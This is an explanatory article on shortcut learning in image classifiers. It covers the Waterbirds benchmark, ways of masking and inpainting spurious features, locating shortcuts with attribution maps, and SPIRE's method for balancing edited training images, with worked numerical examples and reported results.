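# Editing training data to prevent shortcut learning: masking, inpainting and synthetic counterfactual samples

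## Shortcut learning and why one would edit the training data

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model gets its training examples right by using a rule that stops working when the model goes into use. It mostly concerns classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns from examples labelled with the correct class, but the label doesn't show which part of an image should matter. If most photographs of malignant skin lesions in a collection happen to include a ruler, the rule "ruler means malignant" scores well on that collection but fails in a clinic that uses no rulers.

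One remedy is to edit the training images before training starts, by painting the rulers out or adding copies of the benign images with rulers in them, until the ruler no longer predicts the label. Researchers call this static data augmentation. It is an alternative to methods that leave the images unchanged and change how the model trains.

### The Waterbirds benchmark

The standard test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.

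The bird is the relevant feature here, the one the classifier is meant to use. The background is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the dataset but is not what the task is about. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works on the training data but fails when that feature no longer correlates with the label. Which feature counts as spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's appearance would be spurious. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that data collection introduces, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

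A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. The Waterbirds training set has four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these 4,795 images and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% in the worst group. The average hides the poor worst-group result because it weights each group by its share of the training set, and the smallest group makes up about 1%. The network classified every training image correctly, so it had evidently memorised the exceptions without learning much from them.

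Large pretrained models have the same weakness. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) tested models on Waterbirds without training them on it. CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, got 31.5% in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, got 70.6% even when told to ignore the background. *SpurLens* (2025) found the weakness in every multimodal language model it examined, but cautions that images with pasted birds look odd, which alone could cause errors. The test itself may therefore explain some of the errors on Waterbirds.

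### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training set. This average ignores the spurious feature, as Jiang, Xie and colleagues note in their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024). Training can therefore favour any rule that lowers the average error, including one that relies on the spurious feature.

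Suppose a dataset has 1,000 bird images, half of them of waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in 950. A rule that classifies birds by background (water means waterbird) is right on 950 images. A rule that uses the shape of the bill and feet is right 90% of the time whatever the background, so it is right on 900. Ordinary training favours the background rule because its average error is lower.

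We can now add 900 counterfactual samples. A counterfactual sample is a copy of a training example with only one feature changed. Here, each one shows a bird from a matched image on the opposite background, with its original label.

| Rule | Right among the original 1,000 | Right among the added 900 | Right among all 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 950 | 0 | 950 (50%) |
| Shape | 900 | 810 | 1,710 (90%) |

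Adding 450 images to each class makes matched and mismatched images equally common among waterbirds and among landbirds. In this balanced distribution, the background does not predict the label. Working out how many images to add takes more care with real datasets, which have uneven classes and several spurious features.

The figure of 810 depends on the birds being as easy to recognize in edited images as in real ones. If cutting and pasting damaged them enough to lower the shape rule's accuracy on the copies to 60%, its total would drop to 1,440, still well above the background rule's. A visible trace of editing would do more harm, because a rule could then follow the background in unedited images, predict the opposite in edited ones, and get 1,850 right.

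The imperfect evidence in the example cannot fully explain shortcut learning, because networks also learn shortcuts when a perfect rule exists. In Waterbirds, the bird's shape completely determines the label, but networks still rely on the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* with a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with 300 input features. One feature predicted the label perfectly, and another agreed with the label 90% of the time but had values ten times as large. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on test data in which the second feature usually disagreed with the label.

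Their explanation is based on the margin, the distance by which a classifier gets an example right. When several rules fit the data perfectly, gradient-based training of a linear model tends towards the rule with the largest minimum margin relative to the size of its weights. A shortcut feature with large values produces a large margin with only a small weight, so training favours it. The shortcut fails on the exceptions, and the model fits those using the random noise particular to each one. This matches what happened to the 56 waterbirds on land.

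The order in which a network learns features also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves for a small neural network that a simple spurious feature grows first, exponentially fast, and then holds back a more complicated relevant one. In this setting, the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger. Accuracy then tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, even when there is enough data for the network to have learned the relevant feature without the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression and reaches the similar conclusion that a network moves from a simple feature to a complex one only when the complex one explains enough extra data to make up for its added complexity. On any of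 these accounts, a few dozen exceptions are too few because a network can fit them and still keep the shortcut, which is much harder with several hundred.

### Removing, randomising or balancing

An editor can break the correlation by removing the spurious feature from every image, randomising it, or adding samples that balance it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, rebuilt Waterbirds with several strengths of correlation between bird and background, and trained the same network on each version with standard training. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the background always matched the bird, 73.8% when it matched the usual 95% of the time, and 91.9% when the backgrounds were balanced. They also replaced every training background with plain grey. The network trained on those images got 95.5% on grey test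 images but 75.2% on normal ones, barely better than the 73.8% without editing. This is probably because it never saw backgrounds vary independently of the label during training, so it had no examples from which to learn to ignore them.

Removal therefore makes most sense when the same edit can be applied to the images the model sees in use, or when the edited image still looks ordinary. A lesion photograph still looks normal without its ruler, unlike a picture of a gull on a grey rectangle, so the poor result for grey backgrounds may not apply to small artefacts.

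Randomising means giving the spurious feature a value that is independent of the label, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether a gull gets a lake or a forest background. This doesn't require knowing which background each image had before. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows that, in a linear model, training only on randomised images brings the weight on the spurious feature to zero. If the training set also includes unedited images, logistic regression gives the feature a smaller weight but not a zero one, because the background still predicts the bird. For example, if the background matches the bird in 95% of images in one half of the training set and 50% in the other, it matches in 72.5% of images overall.

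Many pipelines keep the original images. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes one that gives each training image four new backgrounds and discards any result in which a detector can no longer find the object. The original stays in the training set, so roughly one image in five still has the old correlation.

Balancing, as in the 1,000-image example, keeps every original image and adds mismatched samples until they offset the matched ones. It can cancel the correlation exactly, but only if somebody knows at least roughly which images are matched.

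Edits also differ in whether they require a new label, even when both produce a mismatch between bird and background. Moving a gull from a lake to a forest changes the spurious feature, so the label stays "waterbird". Replacing the gull with a woodpecker on the same lake changes the relevant feature, so the label has to become "landbird".

An edit meant to keep the label can alter the relevant feature by accident, for example by repainting the gull's bill along with the water behind it. Alavi calculates how many such mistakes a classifier can tolerate. Suppose the relevant feature agrees with the label in a share *p* of examples, and another shortcut, which nobody has edited, agrees in a share *ρ*. In the logistic version of the model, the classifier gets every group right only while the share of bad edits stays below (*p* − *ρ*)/(2*p* − 1). With *p* at 98% and *ρ* at 95%, that is about 3%.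 If the edits had randomised every shortcut, the limit would be 50%. The model is a simplification and the exact percentages should not be applied to a real dataset, but it shows that bad edits do the most harm when another shortcut remains in the data. Alavi recommends checking a random sample of the edits before training.

### How software makes the edited images

Some edits need only a flat colour or a cut-out pasted onto another photograph. Edits that have to look natural usually come from a generative model, and two types of model appear repeatedly.

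A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. A generator produces images while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator does little better than chance. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many small steps, often guided by a text prompt. Both types can do inpainting, which means filling a marked region with plausible content while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Roder and Schweighofer chose a GAN to fill the holes left by cut-out birds. They note that diffusion often looks slightly better but needs dozens of steps for each image.

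### Editing beforehand or intervening during training

"Static" editing is finished before training starts, while adaptive augmentation changes the data as the model learns. Examples of adaptive augmentation from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) are injecting random label errors and swapping shortcut features between training samples. The distinction is not sharp, since Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap cuts out the birds and fills in the backgrounds in advance, but pairs them at random during training.

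The usual baselines are two methods that leave the images unchanged. One is GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which focuses training on whichever group currently has the highest error instead of minimising the average error. It needs a group label for every training image and strong regularisation, meaning limits that stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly. When Sagawa and colleagues tested GroupDRO on Waterbirds, a heavy penalty on large network weights raised its worst-group accuracy from 76.9% to 84.6%.

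Kirichenko and colleagues proposed last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network in the ordinary way, discards its final layer, and fits a new one on a small set in which all groups are the same size. The method relies on their finding that a network trained on the standard Waterbirds dataset still reaches 93.7% accuracy in the worst group when the test birds are on a grey background, so the network has learned the bird's features but gives them too little weight.

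Both methods work when the data contain exceptions to learn from. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, ordinary training reached 74.9% accuracy in the worst group, GroupDRO 82.2% and DFR 90.7%. When they deleted the 240 mismatched images from the training set, ordinary training fell to 33.4%, GroupDRO to 27.6% and DFR to 15.1%, while AutoBackSwap, which creates its own mismatched images, reached about 92%. These results are the best argument for editing. Reweighting can only give more weight to the 56 images of waterbirds on land, whereas editing can put the other 1,057 waterbirds on land too.

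Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On the same dataset, ordinary training gets 60.0% in one of these studies and 74.9% in another because the training settings differ. Success on Waterbirds also doesn't guarantee success on other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) judged Waterbirds a valid test, but found that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds in one large comparison, came second worst on another benchmark, NICO++. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

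Editing the data also has practical advantages. GroupDRO and DFR depend on group labels, which Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe as rarely available in practice. An edited dataset works with any model, including one trained years later with unmodified software. It can also be combined with other remedies. In Müller and Berens's medical benchmark, the best models used both a changed training objective and rebalanced data, though the rebalancing was done by repeating rare examples, not by editing. People can also inspect edited images, and a radiologist doesn't need to understand loss functions to spot a lung that the software has redrawn.

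Editing has its own entry price, though. Somebody must know which feature is spurious and, for most methods, where it lies in each image.

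## Finding the shortcut and marking where it lies

Most editing methods use a mask, which marks the pixels the spurious feature occupies in each image. Software can help identify the feature and draw the mask, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that many detection methods still leave a person to decide whether a feature is spurious. Generated counterfactuals can expose a shortcut that nobody has located, but a person or a trusted model still has to judge them.

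### Searching with explanation maps

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each part of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's output. If the maps for malignant lesions repeatedly highlight rulers, the ruler is a likely shortcut. Class-activation maps, such as those from the widely used Grad-CAM method, are coarse attribution maps. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas such as the lower lungs, along with some shortcut features. Finer maps computed from gradients also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations.

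A shortcut that nobody suspects is harder to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They confirmed that adding the same signal to other images made the classifier switch to that class more than 85% of the time.

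On hand X-rays with the tag, the maps were fairly accurate. Their similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But the maps also highlighted the tag for classifiers that did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. No method reliably revealed the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about shortcuts, none of the explanation methods led them to clearly reject the faulty classifiers. With a warning, only one method did, and it requires the user to name the suspected feature in advance. Explanations are therefore more useful for confirming a suspected shortcut than for finding an unknown one. A removal test, like the one in the editing method SPIRE, gives firmer confirmation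 by deleting the suspected object and counting how many predictions change.

One reason saliency maps miss shortcuts is that they can only highlight what is in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training photographs. A misclassified test image had no patch, so Grad-CAM could not reveal the shortcut. Tracing the error back to the training images that had influenced it revealed the patch.

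*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative verdict, proposing a different way to score explanation methods and arguing that some may be effective for unknown shortcuts. Combining saliency maps from many images also helps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the saliency scores within each segment of an image and collects them in a table, which exposed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. This works for shortcuts that a segmentation program can outline, but not for something like a slight blur.

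Delzer and Bender tested spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar attribution maps into clusters for a person to inspect. They tried it on nine dataset versions with known shortcuts and got usable labels for five. It worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness. On face photographs where a watermark's opacity correlated with the label, only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one small group belonged there.

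On tissue slides, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that partly covered a few of them and missed the colour difference between slides from two hospitals. The bar appeared in only one class, so it may have been a second shortcut. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender had to outline the clusters by eye. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced their results.

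Once someone suspects a shortcut, maps of the image regions that matter to a model can help locate it. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare maps from three models: the classifier under examination, a reference classifier trained on roughly balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute. They divide each image into a grid and rank the cells by importance to each model. The shortcut probably lies where the classifier's ranking agrees with the attribute model's in ways that the reference classifier's doesn't explain. An earlier version, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), combined the rankings across the whole dataset. In the 2026 paper, Achara and colleagues instead group images with similar patterns and find that one dataset can contain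 several such patterns, so a single mask applied to every image could miss part of the shortcut.

### Testing images without the diagnostic region

Another way to look for shortcuts doesn't require guessing what they are. If a classifier can still diagnose a lung disease from an X-ray with the lungs removed, it must be using information from elsewhere in the image.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 93,203 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye labelled for glaucoma. They trained the same type of network on five versions of each dataset: the full images, images with the lungs or optic disc removed along their outline, images with a rectangle around that region removed, images with only the outlined region kept, and images with only the rectangle kept. They measured performance by AUC, the probability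 that a classifier scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The chest X-ray classifiers did well on images with the lungs masked out. Every classifier scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on effusion (fluid around the lungs) when its test images had the same masking as its training images. The lowest score for any condition was 0.74, for pneumonia with the whole rectangle removed. A radiology resident with five years' experience found two of the 35 cases of these conditions in images without lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are missing.

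The eye photographs gave the opposite result. Classifiers trained and tested without the optic disc scored 0.58 when the disc was removed along its outline and 0.44 when the whole rectangle around it was removed. With only the disc visible, they scored 0.78, better than the 0.68 for full images.

An above-chance score shows that the masked images still contain information correlated with the label, but not that this information is spurious. The heart is relevant to diagnosing an enlarged heart, and some fluid from an effusion may lie outside the lung mask. Patthe characteristics of patients also carry information. A simple model given only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 on effusion. The image classifiers scored well above that, so these three facts alone probably don't explain their results. The outline of a removed lung can also reveal its shape, which is why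 the rectangular version matters.

The score also does not prove that a classifier trained on full images uses the same information, since a network trained on images without lungs has to use something else. Sourget and colleagues have more direct evidence. For all five conditions, the classifier trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. However, the lungs-only images were less like full images in the network's internal representation (a similarity of 0.76, against 0.90 for images without lungs), so their unfamiliarity may account for part of the gap.

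A chance-level score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because the shortcut can lie inside the region. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma, but changing the size of the disc masks strongly affected the eye classifiers' output. An attribution map that highlights the disc would look reassuring here, but it can't show whether the classifier used the disc's size or the features inside it that doctors use.

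### Ways of making a mask

Drawing around a known spurious feature by hand is usually the most accurate but slowest way to mark it. Existing annotations can save this work. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes objects using outlines from COCO, a public photo collection. It still skips objects that cover less than 1.5% or more than 20% of the image, overlap much with others or lie close to the edge. Such rules improve the edits but leave the shortcut in the images that are hardest to edit.

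Marking the artefact with colour-based superpixels is quicker. Software divides the image into superpixels, which are small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and a person or a colour rule selects the ones that belong to the artefact. This works well for a bright blue sticker on skin but badly for a transparent ruler or a brown mark beside a brown lesion, because one superpixel can then cover both the artefact and the skin.

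Attribution maps take almost no extra work once a classifier exists, but class-activation heatmaps don't follow the boundaries of objects (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024, *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*). Some methods use these maps to separate a bird from its background without annotations. This is risky when the classifier already relies on the background, such as water, because the map may highlight the water instead of the bird. The edit would then keep the water and replace the bird.

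The most common automatic method in recent work combines two pretrained models, neither of which needs training on the new dataset. Grounding DINO takes an image and a phrase such as "ruler" and returns a box around each match, with a confidence score. Segment Anything then turns each box into a precise mask. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* uses a phrase that names the relevant object, then inverts the object's mask to mark the background for replacement.

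Mumuni and Mumuni applied this pair to medical and agricultural images, using descriptions such as "white patch" for a brain tumour, and report cutting annotation time by up to 94%. The main error was that Grounding DINO often marked something even when the object was absent. This matters for shortcuts because a ruler that appears mostly in malignant images is absent from most benign ones. The false boxes tended to cover a large part of the image, so a size limit could remove most of them, but this helps less when the spurious feature is itself large.

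*Inference Dynamics* (2026) marks dogs with a similar pair of models but uses other checks. It discards detections with a confidence below 0.25 and measures how well the two models' outlines agree. After filling in the hole left by a dog, it runs the detector again to look for any remaining dog. *Corner Cases* (2025) compared Grounding DINO's boxes with the existing annotations in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average overlap was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match, but 139 of the 1,000 classes fell below 0.8. ImageNet's classes are mostly everyday objects and animals, so performance on unusual medical artefacts could be worse.

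### Masks that are too small or too large

A mask that is too small leaves a rim of the object behind. A classifier may still recognise a ruler from a thin line of its edge, and inpainting software may continue the line into the hole. The usual remedy is dilation, which widens the mask by a few pixels on every side. *Partition-Aware Unlearning* widens its masks by about six pixels and *Corner Cases* by about seven. Even with wider masks, *Corner Cases* found that the backgrounds still contained cues to the label after inpainting.

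A mask that is too large can cover the relevant feature. If a ruler touches a lesion, a mask a few pixels too wide can erase part of the lesion's border, which doctors use in diagnosis. A larger mask also requires the inpainting software to generate more of the image.

Mask size can itself become a shortcut. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one diagnosis, the classifier trained on optic discs reached an AUC of 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. Whoever makes the masks should therefore widen them by the same amount in every class and check whether mask size alone predicts the label.

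### Shortcuts that occupy no region

Some spurious features are spread over the whole image. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied such features in *Invisible Shortcuts*, which looks at vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Cameras and image-processing software leave faint traces in the pixels, and these traces can correlate with what the image shows. In one large collection of web images, for example, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

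To test whether such correlations cause shortcut learning, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed ImageNet with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class, applied it to a chosen share of that class's images and gave the rest a random setting. As the share rose, the trained networks became better at identifying the JPEG setting, and the setting interfered more with their recognition of objects. They also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, which nobody had manipulated. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell noticeably only when the correlation was strong.

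The natural correlation between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet is weak, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the harm there is probably small. A medical dataset where one hospital supplies most of the cancer cases could have a much stronger correlation between scanner and diagnosis.

No mask can isolate these traces, but some edits to the whole image can make a network less sensitive to them. Giving every image a random JPEG setting reduced the network's ability to identify the setting to close to chance. Camera traces are harder to remove. Blurring images during training had little effect on sensitivity to them, but combining blur with colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced sensitivity to both kinds of trace. Stojnić and colleagues also added a small layer to finished encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG setting. This made the encoders less sensitive to other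 traces too, without reducing their ability to recognise objects.

Replacing real photographs with generated ones doesn't solve the problem. Networks trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings, were about as sensitive to these traces as networks trained on real photographs.

### Which shortcuts to edit out

Editing is a good choice when somebody can name the spurious feature and software can change it without changing the relevant one. A mask is needed only when the spurious feature occupies part of the image.

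| Kind of shortcut | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate object with a clear outline | Ruler, hospital tag, pacemaker | Mark it and remove it, or add it to images of the other class |
| Surroundings of the relevant object | Water behind a bird | Mark the object, invert the mask and replace the background |
| Property of the whole image that software can vary | JPEG compression, blur | Vary it at random in every class, without a mask |
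| Property of the whole image that software can't reliably vary | Traces of a camera or scanner | Collect images from more devices, or change the training or the model |
| Property of the relevant object itself | Size of the optic disc | Don't mask it; collect or reweight examples so that it no longer predicts the label |
| Not yet identified | Good results on X-rays without lungs | Keep looking, with data from other sources or generated counterfactuals, before editing anything |

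## Choosing which edited images to add, and how many

After a spurious feature is marked, someone still has to choose which images to edit and how many edited copies to add. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced SPIRE, a method for making both choices based on the make-up of the training data. It applies mainly to classifiers that detect one object by relying on another.

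Plumb and colleagues' main example is a classifier that detects tennis rackets in COCO photographs. It detected 86.6% of rackets when a person was also in the picture and 41.2% when nobody was. Its false alarms all came from images with people. When they covered the people but left the rackets visible in images that contained both, the classifier changed its answer 63% of the time.

### Testing every pair of objects

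SPIRE repeats this removal test for each pair of objects that appears together in at least 25 training images, about 2,700 pairs in COCO. For 29 of them, covering the second object changed the classifier's answer about the first at least 40% of the time. The median across pairs was only 7.7%, so the grey boxes used as covers probably don't explain the high rates by themselves. A person can then decide which of the patterns are spurious.

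Some of the shortcuts were negative, meaning that the classifier treated one object as evidence against another. For example, ties rarely appear with cats in COCO, and the classifier had learned to predict no tie when a cat was present. The test may miss other negative shortcuts because it needs photographs containing both objects, which are scarce when the objects rarely appear together.

### Four splits and a balanced target

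SPIRE sorts the training images into four splits, depending on whether they contain the object to be detected (Main) and the spurious object (Spurious). In the racket example, the splits are:

- **Both:** a racket and a person
- **Just Main:** a racket and no person
- **Just Spurious:** a person and no racket
- **Neither:** no racket and no person

These splits correspond to the four groups in Waterbirds. Editing a copy of an image moves it from one split to another. For example, covering the person in an image from Both produces a new image for Just Main.

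The target is a balanced distribution, in which people appear in half of the images with rackets and half of the images without rackets. The share of images with rackets stays the same.

Using the spurious object's overall frequency instead of one half would also make the two objects independent, but it could change the data drastically. In COCO, dining tables appear in 76% of fork images but only 10% of all images. Fork images with tables outnumber those without by about three to one, and matching the overall frequency would make those without tables the majority by nine to one.

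### Working out the number of edits

Suppose a training set has 200 images, of which 100 contain a racket and 100 contain a person. Let *p* be the share of images with a person that also contain a racket. If *p* is 0.9, there are 90 images in Both, 10 in Just Main, 10 in Just Spurious and 90 in Neither. A model that predicts a racket whenever there is a person, and no racket otherwise, is right for 180 of the 200 images.

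SPIRE keeps the originals and fills the two small splits with edited copies from the two large ones. It uses four edits:

- Cover the person in an image from Both, which adds to Just Main.
- Cover the racket in an image from Both, which adds to Just Spurious.
- Paste a racket into an image from Neither, which adds to Just Main.
- Paste a person into an image from Neither, which adds to Just Spurious.

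Each small split needs 80 more images, so each edit has to supply 40. The large splits have 90 images each, so SPIRE applies each edit to an image with probability 40/90, or 0.444. In general, this probability is (2*p* − 1)/(2*p*). All four splits then have 90 images, and the rule "person means racket" is right only half the time.

An older method edits images without regard to the make-up of the dataset. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed one randomly chosen object from each image and filled the hole by inpainting. Plumb and colleagues call this method QCEC and calculated how it would change the same 200 images.

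| Split | Original | After SPIRE | After QCEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Just Main | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Just Spurious | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

QCEC removes the racket from about half the images in Both and the person from the other half, which adds 45 images to each small split. It also removes the object from the 20 images that had only one of the two, and adds the edited copies to Neither. After this, 62% of images with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of images without a person. The correlation is weaker than before, but relying on the person still helps a model predict the racket.

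Random removal did help in Shetty and colleagues' own experiments. On UnRel, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual situations, it raised the mean average precision over all objects from 0.50 to 0.54. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't.

Random choice worked badly for segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. It often picked large things such as beds and mountains, which are hard to inpaint, and the overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.377 to 0.320. Favouring small objects brought the overlap back to 0.379.

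### Keeping the edits from predicting the label

SPIRE's second aim is for half of the edited images to contain Main. If the only edit were to cover the people in images from Both, every grey box would appear in an image with a racket, and the classifier could learn that a grey box means a racket. In the 200-image example, 40 of the 80 images with grey boxes contain a racket, as do 40 of the 80 with pasted objects, so neither kind of edit predicts the label.

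This doesn't work for negative correlations. If *p* is 0.1, the small splits are Both and Neither, with 10 images each. SPIRE can fill Both only by adding objects and Neither only by removing them. It still brings every split to 90 images, but pasted objects now appear only in images with a racket, and grey boxes only in images without one.

The second aim also fails when edits can't change the label. Plumb and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish runways from streets, and it relied on aeroplanes. Covering an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE can only change the aeroplanes. It makes one edited copy of every image, covering any aeroplanes with grey boxes or pasting an aeroplane in if there are none. Aeroplanes then appear in half the images of each class, but the grey boxes are as strongly correlated with runways as the aeroplanes were.

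### Adjusting for uneven classes

Full balance can be impractical when an object is rare in the dataset. Only about 3% of COCO images contain a tennis racket, and about 1% contain sheep. To put sheep in half of the images without dogs, an editor would have to add about 98 edited sheep images for every real one.

For uneven classes, SPIRE settles for making Main and Spurious independent. When the correlation is positive, it takes images from Both and makes *δ* copies without Spurious and another *δ* without Main. It chooses the smallest positive *δ* that makes Main equally common with and without Spurious. The condition simplifies to:

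Both × Neither = (Just Main + *δ*) × (Just Spurious + *δ*)

Suppose there are 90 images in Both, 10 in Just Main, 400 in Just Spurious and 300 in Neither. Then *δ* is 50, because 90 × 300 equals (10 + 50) × (400 + 50). After the 100 edits, rackets appear in one-sixth of the images with people and one-sixth of those without. People appear in 60% of each class instead of 50%, but they no longer predict the label.

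When the correlation is negative, SPIRE pastes Spurious into equal numbers of images from Just Main and Neither. Whether the correlation is positive or negative, half of the edited images contain Main, but far fewer of the originals do, so a model can still use traces of editing as a clue to the label.

Too many edited images can also reduce accuracy on real ones. For the full COCO dataset, Plumb and colleagues therefore tried scaling *δ* to between 10% and 100% of its calculated value and tuned the scale separately for each pair.

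### The recall gap and the hallucination gap

The shortcut is usually still useful on ordinary test data, so accuracy there can't show whether the method has worked. Plumb and colleagues measured accuracy on each split separately, using only unedited images, and calculated two gaps between these accuracies.

The recall gap is accuracy on Both minus accuracy on Just Main, which for rackets is 86.6% minus 41.2%, or 45.4 points. The hallucination gap is accuracy on Neither minus accuracy on Just Spurious, and it measures how much more often the classifier reports a racket that isn't there when a person is present. For rackets, it is only 0.5 points. But so many images have a person and no racket that about 40% of the classifier's errors came from Just Spurious, even though it was 99.5% accurate on those images.

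These figures depend on the confidence threshold above which the classifier reports a racket. For uneven classes, Plumb and colleagues average the size of each gap over the full range of thresholds. They also report balanced average precision, which weights the splits as in the balanced distribution. A classifier could close the recall gap by getting worse at finding rackets in images with people, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if the balanced score does not fall.

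### What SPIRE achieved

The table gives average precision as a percentage, before and after SPIRE. For all of COCO, the original score is a mean over the object classes and the balanced score is a mean over the 29 pairs. Each change in a gap is relative to the gap's original size.

| Task | Balanced average precision | Original average precision | Recall gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
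| All of COCO, 29 pairs | 46.2 → 47.3 | 64.1 → 63.7 | −14.2% | −28.1% |
| Tennis rackets only | 79.9 → 80.5 | 93.9 → 92.9 | −31.3% | −27.3% |
| Skin lesions with stickers | 71.0 → 76.4 | 78.3 → 78.8 | −20.5% | −39.0% |
| Runway or street | 48.9 → 83.2 | 95.0 → 92.8 | −82.1% | −75.5% |

On COCO, SPIRE targeted all 29 shortcuts at once, and balanced average precision rose for 21 of them. The lesion result is less certain because so few malignant lesions had stickers that Plumb and colleagues had to use edited images in that evaluation.

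They also tested the COCO classifier on UnRel and SpatialSense, two other collections of objects in unusual contexts, without training it on either. Mean average precision rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel and from 20.3 to 20.7 on SpatialSense. The SpatialSense gain is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

The main alternative was feature splitting, which does not edit the images. As *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021) explains, it divides a network's features into two halves and dedicates one to learning objects that appear without their usual context. Feature splitting lowered balanced average precision to 44.7 on COCO and 47.8 on runways.

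### Why the gains range from 1 point to 34

The shortcuts initially lowered the classifiers' scores by very different amounts. The runway classifier scored 95.0 on the original distribution and 48.9 on the balanced one, so it had 46 points to recover, compared with only 14 for the racket classifier.

Adding edited images can also raise accuracy on one split while lowering it on another. After SPIRE, the racket classifier got better at images without people and worse at images with them. This narrowed the recall gap by almost a third but raised the balanced score by only 0.6 points. Some of the gap may be unrelated to the shortcut and impossible to fix by balancing the data, since a racket in a player's hand may be easier to see than one lying in a corner.

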